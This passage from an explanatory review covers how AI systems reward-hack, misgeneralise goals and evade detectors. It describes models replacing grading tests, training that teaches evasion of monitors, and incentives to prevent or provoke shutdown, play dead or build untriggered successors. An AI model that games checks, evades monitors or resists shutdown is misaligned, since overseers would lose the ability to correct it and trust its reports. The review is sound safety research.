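The new signal ranked first, with an average AUROC of 0.958. At the threshold that caught 95% of faulty steps, its false-alarm rate was 12.8%, compared with 22.0% for the earlier prediction-error detector. But a control that used only the forward model, with the same calibration and smoothing, matched its AUROC within statistical error and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Working backwards added no measurable benefit, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. Most of the improvement came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, which raised the AUROC by 0.040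 in a test at medium severity. Setting a separate baseline for each moment of a run added 0.009.

The controls changed other conclusions too. When the researchers pretended that a fault had begun partway through normal runs, 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to detect it. In an early pilot without the controls, knowing the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09, but with the controls the gain was 0.01. Published results that lack such controls may therefore overstate how well detectors work.

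The later study's main comparison covers only the four faults whose severity the researchers could adjust reliably in all six tasks, so the rise from 0.874 to 0.958 between the two studies doesn't measure progress. The comparison leaves out the two hardest faults from LunarLander, because each failed that test in four tasks. Where the researchers could test delayed readings, the new signal scored about 0.68 on both LunarLander and Breakout, no better than the best result in the first study. A false-alarm rate of 12.8% would still mean about 128,000 false alarms in a million steps.

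### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

In these tests, the agent was sound and the researchers broke something around it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had earlier tried to detect agents that were themselves pursuing the wrong goal. They trained neural networks of different sizes on flawed proxy rewards. In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was short journeys for everyone, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged into the traffic, while large ones stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down but the stopped car never completed its journey.

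The change came suddenly at a certain network size, so extending the trend from smaller networks could not have predicted it. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task in which the detector has a trusted policy, usually a small network with acceptable but not outstanding results, and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. Their detectors ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action. They used either the average difference over the run or the range between the smallest and largest differences as the anomaly signal.

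Across five tasks in traffic control and pandemic response, the three detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, and each detector fell below 0.60 on at least one task. In the pandemic task, a detector based on the average difference scored 0.45, while the one based on the range scored 0.88. This may be because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one mainly at a few moments, when they imposed restrictions unusually early, and averaging over the run hid those moments.

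The samples were small. The pandemic task had 6 problematic policies and 7 acceptable ones, which makes 42 possible pairs, so a score of 0.88 means the detector ranked 37 pairs correctly. One traffic task had only 10 policies, 7 of them problematic. All three detectors reached a best F1 score of 0.824 on it, the same score they would get by calling every policy problematic. The task was also easier than a real one in one respect, because the researchers left out every policy they found hard to label.

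### The coin and the cheese

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal because its training never distinguished that goal from the right one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied it in CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right-hand wall, sometimes jumping over the coin.

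They tested whether the agent could avoid this by asking a mentor for help. The mentor was another agent that they had trained on levels with the coin in random places. They tried several rules for when to ask, on 1,000 levels each.

Five of the rules made the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take, and all five did better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Deep-SVDD, an established anomaly detector, worked better than the uncertainty rules when applied to the game images or to the features that the agent's network computed from them, especially with the features.

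When the agent asked the mentor for help equally often, asking at random moments worked clearly better than following the uncertainty rules and about as well as using the anomaly detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor often takes control before the agent makes its mistake.

To see how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules on the changed levels themselves, which designers couldn't do for a situation they hadn't foreseen. Both did far better than random asking, but in different ways:

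| What the rule could use | Share of steps with a request, coin present | Share of steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's own features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The rule with access to the images had learned to ask about the coin, while the one with access to the agent's features had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. Running right had always earned the reward during training, so the network didn't need to track the coin. If so, a detector that relies on those features can't detect that the coin has moved.

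*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in a maze. An agent trained with cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Agents were more likely to go to the cheese if its position had varied at random within a larger area around the corner during training. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Neither was the object from its training, but the agent usually still went towards one of them, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases.

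Benjamin Plaut, who supervised the CoinRun study, reports that in later tests on both games, elaborate detectors did worse than a very simple rule of asking for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. The rule works because an agent that has gone to the wrong place remains stuck in the level, whether or not its features represent the coin. But the rule usually triggers after the mistake, which is acceptable in a game where a mentor can still guide the agent back to the coin but makes the rule useless when the mistake can't be undone.

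*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that look for inconsistent behaviour and departures from a task's expected progress, without needing recorded failures. One part checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, and another uses a vision-and-language model to judge whether the task is advancing. Because these signals measure how the work is going, a strange-looking room doesn't have to raise an alarm if the robot is coping with it.

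### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A detector could recognise novelty perfectly and still detect danger poorly. Suppose that in a million steps, 1,000 are unfamiliar, 100 are dangerous and 60 are both. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 1,000 unfamiliar steps, catching 60 of the dangerous ones, missing the other 40 and raising 940 false alarms.

Novelty detectors can raise false alarms because harmless novelty, such as the cleaning robot's new meeting room, is common. Comparing a policy with a trusted one can also raise false alarms, because a better policy also behaves differently from the trusted one. In the electricity network described earlier, four standard novelty scores identified unfamiliar episodes fairly well but didn't predict which of them would go badly.

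Dangerous situations can also look familiar. The delayed readings in LunarLander were all genuine but out of date, so a pilot who relies on them might fire an engine for a position the spacecraft has already left. Similarly, a robot that puts bleach into a bucket every night could do so when someone has left another chemical in it. If the robot's sensors can't detect the chemical, the scene will look the same as it does on safe nights.

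Such a change can defeat training when a model has learned "saferous" responses, which are safe only while some condition holds. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules, can be described this way. The model learned to refuse harmful requests in the forms that appeared in training, and the attacker finds a form it did not learn to refuse.

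A novelty detector helps here only if it detects that the condition no longer holds. But every new situation differs from the training data in many ways, such as the date, the lighting and the exact wording of a request. Nearly all of these differences are irrelevant, so a detector that responded to every one would constantly raise false alarms, and it's impossible to tell from normal data which one matters.

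*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that common methods don't measure novelty properly. Feature distances detect only unusual features, which can reveal little, as the CoinRun agent shows. An alarm based on uncertainty can fire on familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. For example, a network that sorts floors into carpet and tile may be unsure about a worn patch it has seen hundreds of times, because the patch is hard to classify. It may also be 99% sure that a lawn is carpet, since a lawn looks much more like carpet than like tile.

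The paper calls the resulting errors irreducible, meaning that they remain however well engineers carry out the method. It argues that the mismatch persists even with larger models, more data, better uncertainty estimates, combinations of features with uncertainty, or training on examples of anomalies. These changes may improve results on particular tests, but the detector still measures properties of the network's classes or features rather than whether the input came from a source unlike the training data, which is what the designers wanted to know.

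### What can a detector learn from normal data?

Even a method that asked the right question would face mathematical limits. One limit applies when normal and anomalous cases can produce the same readings. Let P be the distribution of readings in normal conditions and Q the distribution in anomalous ones, and suppose that the detector fires whenever a reading falls in a set A. Its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its miss rate is 1 − Q(A), so

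false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)] ≥ 1 − d(P, Q),

where d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of readings. For example, suppose a reading is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 on normal nights and anywhere between 8 and 18 on anomalous ones. The distance d is 0.8, so the two error rates always add up to at least 20%. A threshold of 10 gives no false alarms and 20% misses, and a threshold of 8 gives the reverse. More data can't help. Only a sensor that separates the two cases better can.

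The other limit applies even if normal and anomalous cases never overlap. Suppose there are 10,000 possible situations, of which 5,000 are normal and equally common, and a detector has seen 1,000 of the normal ones. Without any assumption about which situations resemble each other, it cannot tell the remaining 4,000 normal situations from the 5,000 anomalous ones. To catch 95% of anomalies on average, it has to flag 95% of all unseen situations. Since 80% of future normal cases will be unseen, its false-alarm rate is 76%.

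An assumption about the shape of the data can remove most of this error. If the designers know that normal situations form one unbroken interval on a line, the detector can flag everything outside the range it has seen. After 999 random normal readings spread evenly over the interval, a new normal reading falls outside that range only 0.2% of the time on average, and the detector catches every anomaly that lies beyond the interval. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the assumption rather than from additional data. A detector can learn to recognise novelty if normal and anomalous cases differ in something it can measure and the designers' assumptions about the normal cases are roughly right.

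This is an example of a No Free Lunch theorem. Ebtekar and colleagues give a simple counting version. Suppose each of 19 situations is either safe or dangerous, and a learner has seen 3 of them, all safe. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to label the other 16. Each of those 16 is dangerous in exactly half of the labellings, so the data alone give no reason to expect either label.

People would still guess that a situation similar to the safe ones is probably safe, but they bring that assumption to the data. The learner can't justify such an assumption just by noting that it worked on earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to the sequence of problems, since any pattern in the past ones is compatible with every possible next one. They propose favouring explanations that are short or easy to find given what is already known. This idea underlies the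 prior in Golden Handcuffs, and it gives a reason to doubt that a rule will continue in new conditions, but it does not provide a practical detector.

Ebtekar and colleagues also suggest a way to tell which failures better algorithms could fix. Image classifiers sometimes separate water birds from land birds by checking for water in the background. If an ideal learner with the same photographs would avoid this mistake, researchers should improve the algorithm; otherwise, they need to supply more information. By this test, CoinRun involves both kinds of failure. No algorithm could tell from the original levels whether the designers cared about the coin or the wall, because the two always appeared together. But an algorithm with access to the images could notice that the coin had moved, which would be enough reason to ask for clarification.

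### Monitors in current use

Developers already run imperfect detectors on deployed language models. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers alongside its Claude models to detect misuse.

A monitor with a high miss rate can still be useful behind other safeguards. If the other safeguards miss 5 dangers in a million steps, a monitor that catches 60% of those would reduce the number to 2. But it would also have to examine all the safe steps, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would add about 1,000 alarms for someone to check.

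## What happens when the system optimises against its own detector?

The detectors in the last section faced faults and mistakes that nobody had chosen for being hard to catch. A hard maximiser in effect chooses hard-to-catch ones, because it considers many plans and carries out the one with the highest score. Even if the detector misses only a small share of bad plans, the system may carry out one of those.

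Suppose 1% of the plans that a system might consider exploit its proxy, and that these plans outscore all the honest ones. A detector misses 5% of the exploits, independently of one another, and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a given plan is an exploit that the detector misses is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. If the system generates N plans, discards those the detector flags and carries out the best of the rest, it carries out an exploit with probability

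1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^N.

| Plans considered | Chance of carrying out an exploit, 5% miss rate | Same, 0.5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

If the system chose at random among the unflagged plans, it would carry out an exploit about once in 2,000 decisions. When it searches 1,000 plans for the best one, it carries out an exploit about 40% of the time with the same detector. The exploits that pass the detector have the highest scores, so the system picks one whenever its search finds one. It doesn't intend to deceive anyone and needn't know that the detector exists. Reducing the detector's miss rate to a tenth only lets the system consider ten times as many plans at the same risk. At the 5% miss rate, it could consider no more than about 20 plans while keeping the risk below 1%.

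The chance that an exploit gets through depends heavily on what happens after a flag. In the basic loop of a fail-safe trigger, the normal policy proposes only its best plan, and a flag hands control to the fallback. The best of 1,000 plans is almost certainly an exploit, and the detector misses it 5% of the time. That is much better than 39%, but the fallback now runs in 95% of decisions. An operator who finds this too often may let the system move on to its next-best plan, which raises the chance of an exploit passing back to 39%. Restarting the search after every stop has a similar effect. After 14 attempts, the chance that an exploit has passed is just over half.

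The assumption that misses are independent also matters. If the detector has a single blind spot that covers either all the exploits or none, the risk stays at about 5% however many plans the system considers. Real detectors are probably between these cases, because they tend to catch or miss exploits of the same kind together, but a wider search finds more kinds.

Pan and colleagues define an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search. Besides testing the larger networks described earlier, they let the simulated cars adjust their acceleration in finer steps. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell.

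### Staying close to a trusted policy

A common safeguard restricts what the search can reach by penalising a system for behaving unlike a trusted policy. Developers of chatbots use it when they train a language model to score well on a reward model. The trusted policy there is usually an earlier version of the same model. They measure the departure with the KL divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)),

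where π is the new policy, β is the trusted one, and the sum runs over every possible action or sequence of actions. The unit is called a nat. If the trusted policy would behave in some way with probability p, a system that always behaves that way has a divergence of ln(1/p). A budget of 10 nats therefore pays for behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats for behaviour with a probability of 1 in 485 million. A quantilizer obeys a limit of the same type, since with q = 0.01 its divergence from the trusted source is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

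If the trusted policy would never do something, the penalty for doing it is infinite, so no finite limit allows it. Other measures, such as total variation distance, lack this property. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, the cleaning robot could pour the bleach down the drain one night in ten, even if the trusted caretaker never would.

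But developers rarely have the trusted policy itself. They have a model that imitates people, and it may give some probability to actions those people would never take. Suppose the caretaker never pours bleach away, but an imitation trained on limited data gives it a 1% chance. A robot that pours bleach away on 1% of nights then has a divergence of zero from the imitation and an infinite divergence from the caretaker.

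### Why new situations weaken the constraint

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that the gap between person and imitation can be large enough to make the safeguard useless in new situations. The imitation in the proof is an ideal one that predicts the trusted person's actions by Solomonoff induction, in which each extra bit halves a program's starting weight. Let E be an event that has never happened before. The argument then goes as follows:

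1. Take any program that has been predicting the person's actions. Write a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards predicts that the person will follow a plan with a nearly maximal proxy score.
2. The twin needs some extra bits, Δ, to describe E, the proxy and the target score, and to hold a short piece of code that searches for the plan. It therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
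3. Until E happens, nothing the person does can favour the original over the twin. When E first happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitation's total weight.
4. So the imitation gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-maximal plan gives it. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

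If Δ is 100, switching to the near-maximal plan adds at most 69 nats of divergence. This is added only once, however long the system follows the plan afterwards. Over a million actions, the average is less than 0.0001 nats per action, which would look like very faithful imitation.

The pessimistic agents described earlier avoid causing unprecedented events because their models give some probability to disaster following one. Similarly, the imitation gives some probability to the person starting to maximise the proxy after such an event, and a reward-seeking system can amplify that possibility. The system doesn't have to cause the event. If the task isn't urgent, it can imitate the person without using any of its budget until something new happens, then use the whole budget.

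The least obvious part of Δ is the target score, which the twin has to receive multiplied by the probability of the history so far. The proof allows any target below the maximum, so one can choose a target that makes the product short to write down. If the history has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, roughly seven bits for the leading digits and thirty for the exponent are enough to come within 1% of the best score.

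More training data makes the imitation more accurate in familiar situations, but it hardly helps keep the budget safe, which requires every future unprecedented event to take many bits to describe. Reaching a particular time step is an unprecedented event, and some steps take very few bits to describe. After a million steps, the agent has yet to reach step 2²⁰, and after a trillion, it has yet to reach step 2⁴⁰, but writing 40 in binary takes only one more bit than writing 20. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

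The theorem shows that some policy gets a near-maximal proxy score while incurring little penalty, but not that training would find it. The result is alarming only if near-maximal proxy scores are bad for people, which the paper assumes, and if the agent is capable enough to achieve them. A neural network trained on text is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the paper includes an experiment.

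### The teacher who stopped talking

In the experiment, an agent learned to play the teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral, an older open language model, as the student. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Mixtral also served as the trusted policy. The teacher had a fixed budget for its total KL divergence over a conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. The researchers had tried the usual method, a constant penalty per token, but couldn't find a size that worked. Small penalties no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-scoring strategy, and penalties large enough to restrain it prevented it from learning at all.

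With 20 nats, such a teacher mostly sent empty messages and the student sent empty replies, although one might expect the teacher to become warm and encouraging. An empty reply counts as neutral and scores only 0.5, but it is so short that many more exchanges fit in the conversation. For example, if a friendly exchange took 32 tokens and scored 0.9, eight of them would score 7.2 in total. The same 256 tokens would fit 32 silent exchanges of 8 tokens each, which would score 16.

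The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. Once the transcript contained several, Mixtral's own predictions favoured more, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which used budget only once and made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the teacher was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation empty, though it used nearly the whole budget trying.

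The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Pairs in which the first was "better" | Pairs in which the first was "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher and untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher and untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat teacher and 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

More optimisation therefore made the teacher worse and simpler, even under a fairly tight constraint. The researchers find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the teacher moved further from real conversations than the 10 nats it moved from Mixtral, but they did not measure this.

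When the researchers doubled the conversation's length but kept the total divergence budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Developers who monitor only the average per token could miss such a change.

The experiment shows an agent finding a simple behaviour that its imitation of people penalises too little. The evidence comes from only six trained teachers, after the researchers excluded a seventh that had learned too little, and a silent teacher is hardly a catastrophe. The result also doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that near-maximal policies are simple because they are near-maximal, since silence would be simple under any reward.

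### An imitation that leaves room for doubt

The paper's remedy is to measure KL divergence from the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed, which asks for help when its models of the person disagree. As long as the true model of the person remains credible, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Dividing by a smaller number makes the ratio in the KL formula larger, so

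KL(π‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π‖person).

Any policy within the allowed distance of the imitator is then also within that distance of the person. If the person would never do something, the imitator also gives it zero probability, so the penalty for doing it is infinite again.

The drawback of this caution is that a tight budget works only if somebody is there to answer the robot's questions. In the earlier example of the imitator's uncertainty about bleach, the imitator's probabilities added up to 0.8, with 20% left for asking. A robot that never asked would have a divergence of at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, every night, even if it only mopped and swept. It would use up a 10-nat budget in 45 nights. A robot that asked on the remaining 20% of nights could keep its divergence at zero.

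The full version of this imitator takes too much computation, but an ensemble of models might approximate it. The paper expresses reluctance to recommend an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Staying close to what people would do would also limit how far the system could surpass them.

A different use of KL divergence has worked better in practice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in how a model predicts the words of the prompt, but not changes in its answers. On three tasks, this kept the rate of hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. The penalty is meant to preserve how the model represents the task, so the theorem about constraints on behaviour doesn't apply to it directly. It also sets no limit on what the answers might contain.

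### Penalising whatever the detector flags

Developers can also use the detector in training, by taking away reward whenever it fires. If this worked, the system would stop proposing exploits and the trigger would rarely be needed. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They built three tasks with loopholes that the model discovered during training without prompting. In a coding task, it could replace the tests that graded its program. In a medical task, it could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. In a biography-writing task, it could score well by adding false details.

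The experiments used two kinds of detector. The probe was a small network that read the model's internal activity, and the judge was a larger language model that read the answers. In most runs of the coding task, the model learned to hack despite the penalty.

Accuracy measured before training was a poor guide to which detectors would work. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that started out at least as accurate.

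The reward scheme helps to explain this. A program that passed the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. The model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly by the time hacking took off. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, the average rewards were

- hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8,
- trying honestly: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work earns more reward than hacking here, and the detector's errors are random, so the model has no pattern to learn from them. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, hacking would earn more reward once the detector caught fewer than 75% of hacks.

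A detector's catch rate can fall during training even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose 90% of a model's hacks are of a common type that the detector catches 98% of the time, and the rest are of a rare type that it catches 20% of the time. Its overall catch rate is about 90%. Training penalises the common type, so it becomes rarer, but leaves the rare type mostly unpunished. Once only the rare type remains, the same detector catches just 20% of hacks. Such training can therefore teach a system to avoid being flagged rather than to avoid misbehaving.

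Random misses by the detector do much more harm in the search described at the start of this section than in training. In the search, one missed exploit is enough to cause harm, because the system then carries it out. Training responds to the average result of many attempts, so an occasional miss doesn't make hacking worthwhile.

Changing the size of the penalty didn't solve the problem. Weak or infrequent penalties failed to prevent hacking. Stronger penalties suppressed it more often but made more of the reward depend on the detector, which increased the risk of training the model to evade detection. With the strongest setting for the probe, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers.

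Several other changes did help:

- Hacking took over in 60% of unmonitored runs when the coding problems were easier, compared with 100% on the standard set, probably because honest attempts earned more reward.
- More capable judges lost less of their accuracy during training, although all the judges had performed similarly beforehand.
- For the probe, discarding flagged answers worked better than penalising them in some respects, though models still learned to hack. It made no difference for the judge.

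Combining such changes with a more sensitive threshold reduced hacking in the medical task by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. This did not affect performance with the judge, and lowered it by about one point with the probe. In the biography task, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the false biographies in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became common.

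Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance. They used one small model and loopholes they had planted and could label exactly. Developers of larger systems have to penalise hacks they haven't yet imagined, so their detectors probably start with more gaps.

### Keeping the detector separate

One response is to leave the detector out of training and use it only when the system is running. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Qwen3.5-27B, a larger open model, on coding tasks with faulty tests that the model could pass only by cheating. The researchers used a small number of labelled transcripts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished moments when it decided to cheat from moments when it declined.

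While the model runs, software measures its activity in that direction and caps it at a threshold. If the threshold is 3, a reading of 5 becomes 3 and a reading of 2 stays the same. This trigger has an unusual fallback, because the system continues with slightly altered activity instead of stopping. Meek and colleagues report much less cheating without a correspondingly large loss of ability, and the method also worked outside coding. The model is never rewarded for a low reading, so training does not teach it to produce one.

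But a separate detector can share the weaknesses of one that developers used in training. Wong and colleagues took models trained against one judge, whose accuracy had fallen by 43%. When three other judges read the same answers, their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%, although the models had never trained against them. A second detector is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the actual result of the work.

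Developers can also optimise against a separate detector without meaning to. Suppose they train 50 versions of a system, reject every version that the detector flags and release the best-scoring one that remains. If ten of the versions hack and the detector has a 5% chance of missing each one, there is a 40% chance that at least one hacking version passes, and it may well have the highest score.

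Updating the detector helps only if people supply the new hacks it has missed. Wang and colleagues warn that when a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots.

### Preventing or provoking a shutdown

A system that plans ahead might also try to influence whether the trigger fires. Suppose a robot expects 10 points for its night's work, or S points if someone presses its stop button, which has a 50% chance of happening. By giving up 1 point of work, it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

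| Value of being stopped (S) | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The robot does best by preventing a shutdown when S, the score it gets for being stopped, is low, and by provoking one when S is high. It leaves the button alone only if S lies between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove in *Corrigibility* that any value set too low or too high creates these incentives. A robot with an incentive to provoke a shutdown might do damage so that somebody else presses the button if it can't reach the button itself. The same reasoning applies to an automatic trigger, with S as the score the robot expects under its fallback policy.

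Designers can try to choose S so that the robot is indifferent, but the right value depends on what the robot expects from its work, and an indifferent robot has no reason to repair a broken button. Penalties for tampering don't remove the incentive either. Soares and colleagues argue that they only encourage the system to look for ways to influence people that the penalty doesn't cover.

### Learning as if interruptions never happened

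A simpler agent can acquire the same incentive through experience. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, an operator has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The robot can learn from these interruptions to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

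Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, not as part of the world it is learning about. Let I be 1 when the conditions for an interruption hold and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the chance that the robot then follows the interruption policy, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. In a given situation, it takes action a with probability

θI × (probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (probability under its normal policy).

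The agent is safely interruptible if its normal policy still approaches the one that would be best without interruptions. θ has to stay below 1 while the agent is learning so that interruptions don't prevent it from exploring, but θ can rise towards 1 over time.

Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already meet this condition. Q-learning values an action as if the best available action will follow it, while another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but interruptions replace it half the time with one worth nothing. The next step is still worth 10 under Q-learning, but its average value under Sarsa falls to 5, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They prove a similar result for an ideal agent that learns to act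 optimally in every deterministic computable environment.

The condition concerns only the bias that interruptions introduce and doesn't make the interruption policy safe. The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite world without traps, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy gradient methods aren't safely interruptible by default, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so. Developers commonly train language models with methods from that family, including the one that Wong and colleagues used.

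### Playing dead, and successors without a trigger

Ebtekar and Cohen explain how an agent can have an incentive to interfere with its stop button even if it plans as though the button did nothing, which would seem to remove any reason to protect or disable it. Suppose the agent learns that its operators expect the button to work and will scrap any machine that ignores it. The agent plans as though a press would not change its behaviour, so it expects that it would keep working and be scrapped. It may therefore plan to "play dead" by pretending to be off when they press the button. Pretending would lose it reward, so it has a reason to persuade people not to press the button, or to gain enough power that a press no longer matters.

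The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as though no mentor will ever take over. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because its own forecast sets off the trigger, so a mentor can take over and shut it down without waiting for an operator to notice a problem. But a learned approximation could still make bad forecasts for exactly the plans that score highest.

The agent could also avoid its trigger by building a successor that doesn't have one. A mentor who takes over the original agent may then have no power over the successor. Soares and colleagues had already required any solution to the shutdown problem to ensure that an agent builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. They knew of no design that met all their conditions.

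The Golden Handcuffs theorem offers some protection, because building a successor without a trigger counts as an event. With a large enough L, the agent would never be the first to do it. But this event is hard to describe briefly. Software agents and the people who supervise them start other programs all the time, so "starts another program" would soon stop being unprecedented. A test that distinguished a harmless helper from a successor without a trigger would probably need many more bits, and each extra bit doubles the required L.

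### Limiting the search

Soares and colleagues think designers who are blocking a system's harmful searches have already made a mistake: "We should have instead built a system that did not run the search." Nobody knows how to do that in general, but developers can reduce how hard a system searches.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied how the amount of search during training affects hacking. They recorded 325 training runs in which small language models solved programming problems that contained loopholes. At each step, a model wrote between 16 and 64 answers to each problem and learned from the ones that scored well. They counted hacking as having taken over at the first step where at least half the answers were hacks. Writing more answers per problem made this happen sooner, as did presenting the problems from easy to hard. The rate of hacking before training didn't determine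 when it would take over, so testing a model beforehand isn't enough to choose a safe amount of training.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that learns from a few low-compute runs and predicts when hacking will take over under other settings. Its typical estimate was off by about 11%. They used it to find orderings of the same problems that let a model train 97% longer before hacking took over. Reordering gives developers more time to stop training, and it doesn't add a detector to the reward that the model could learn to avoid. But it only delays the hacking, and the method needs earlier runs in which someone has already detected hacking.

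For a running system, the corresponding limit is on the number of plans it considers. In the example at the start of this section, considering only 20 plans kept the risk of an exploit at about 1%. But if one plan in 200 were an honest solution to a difficult problem, the system would find one about 10% of the time with 20 plans and over 99% of the time with 1,000.
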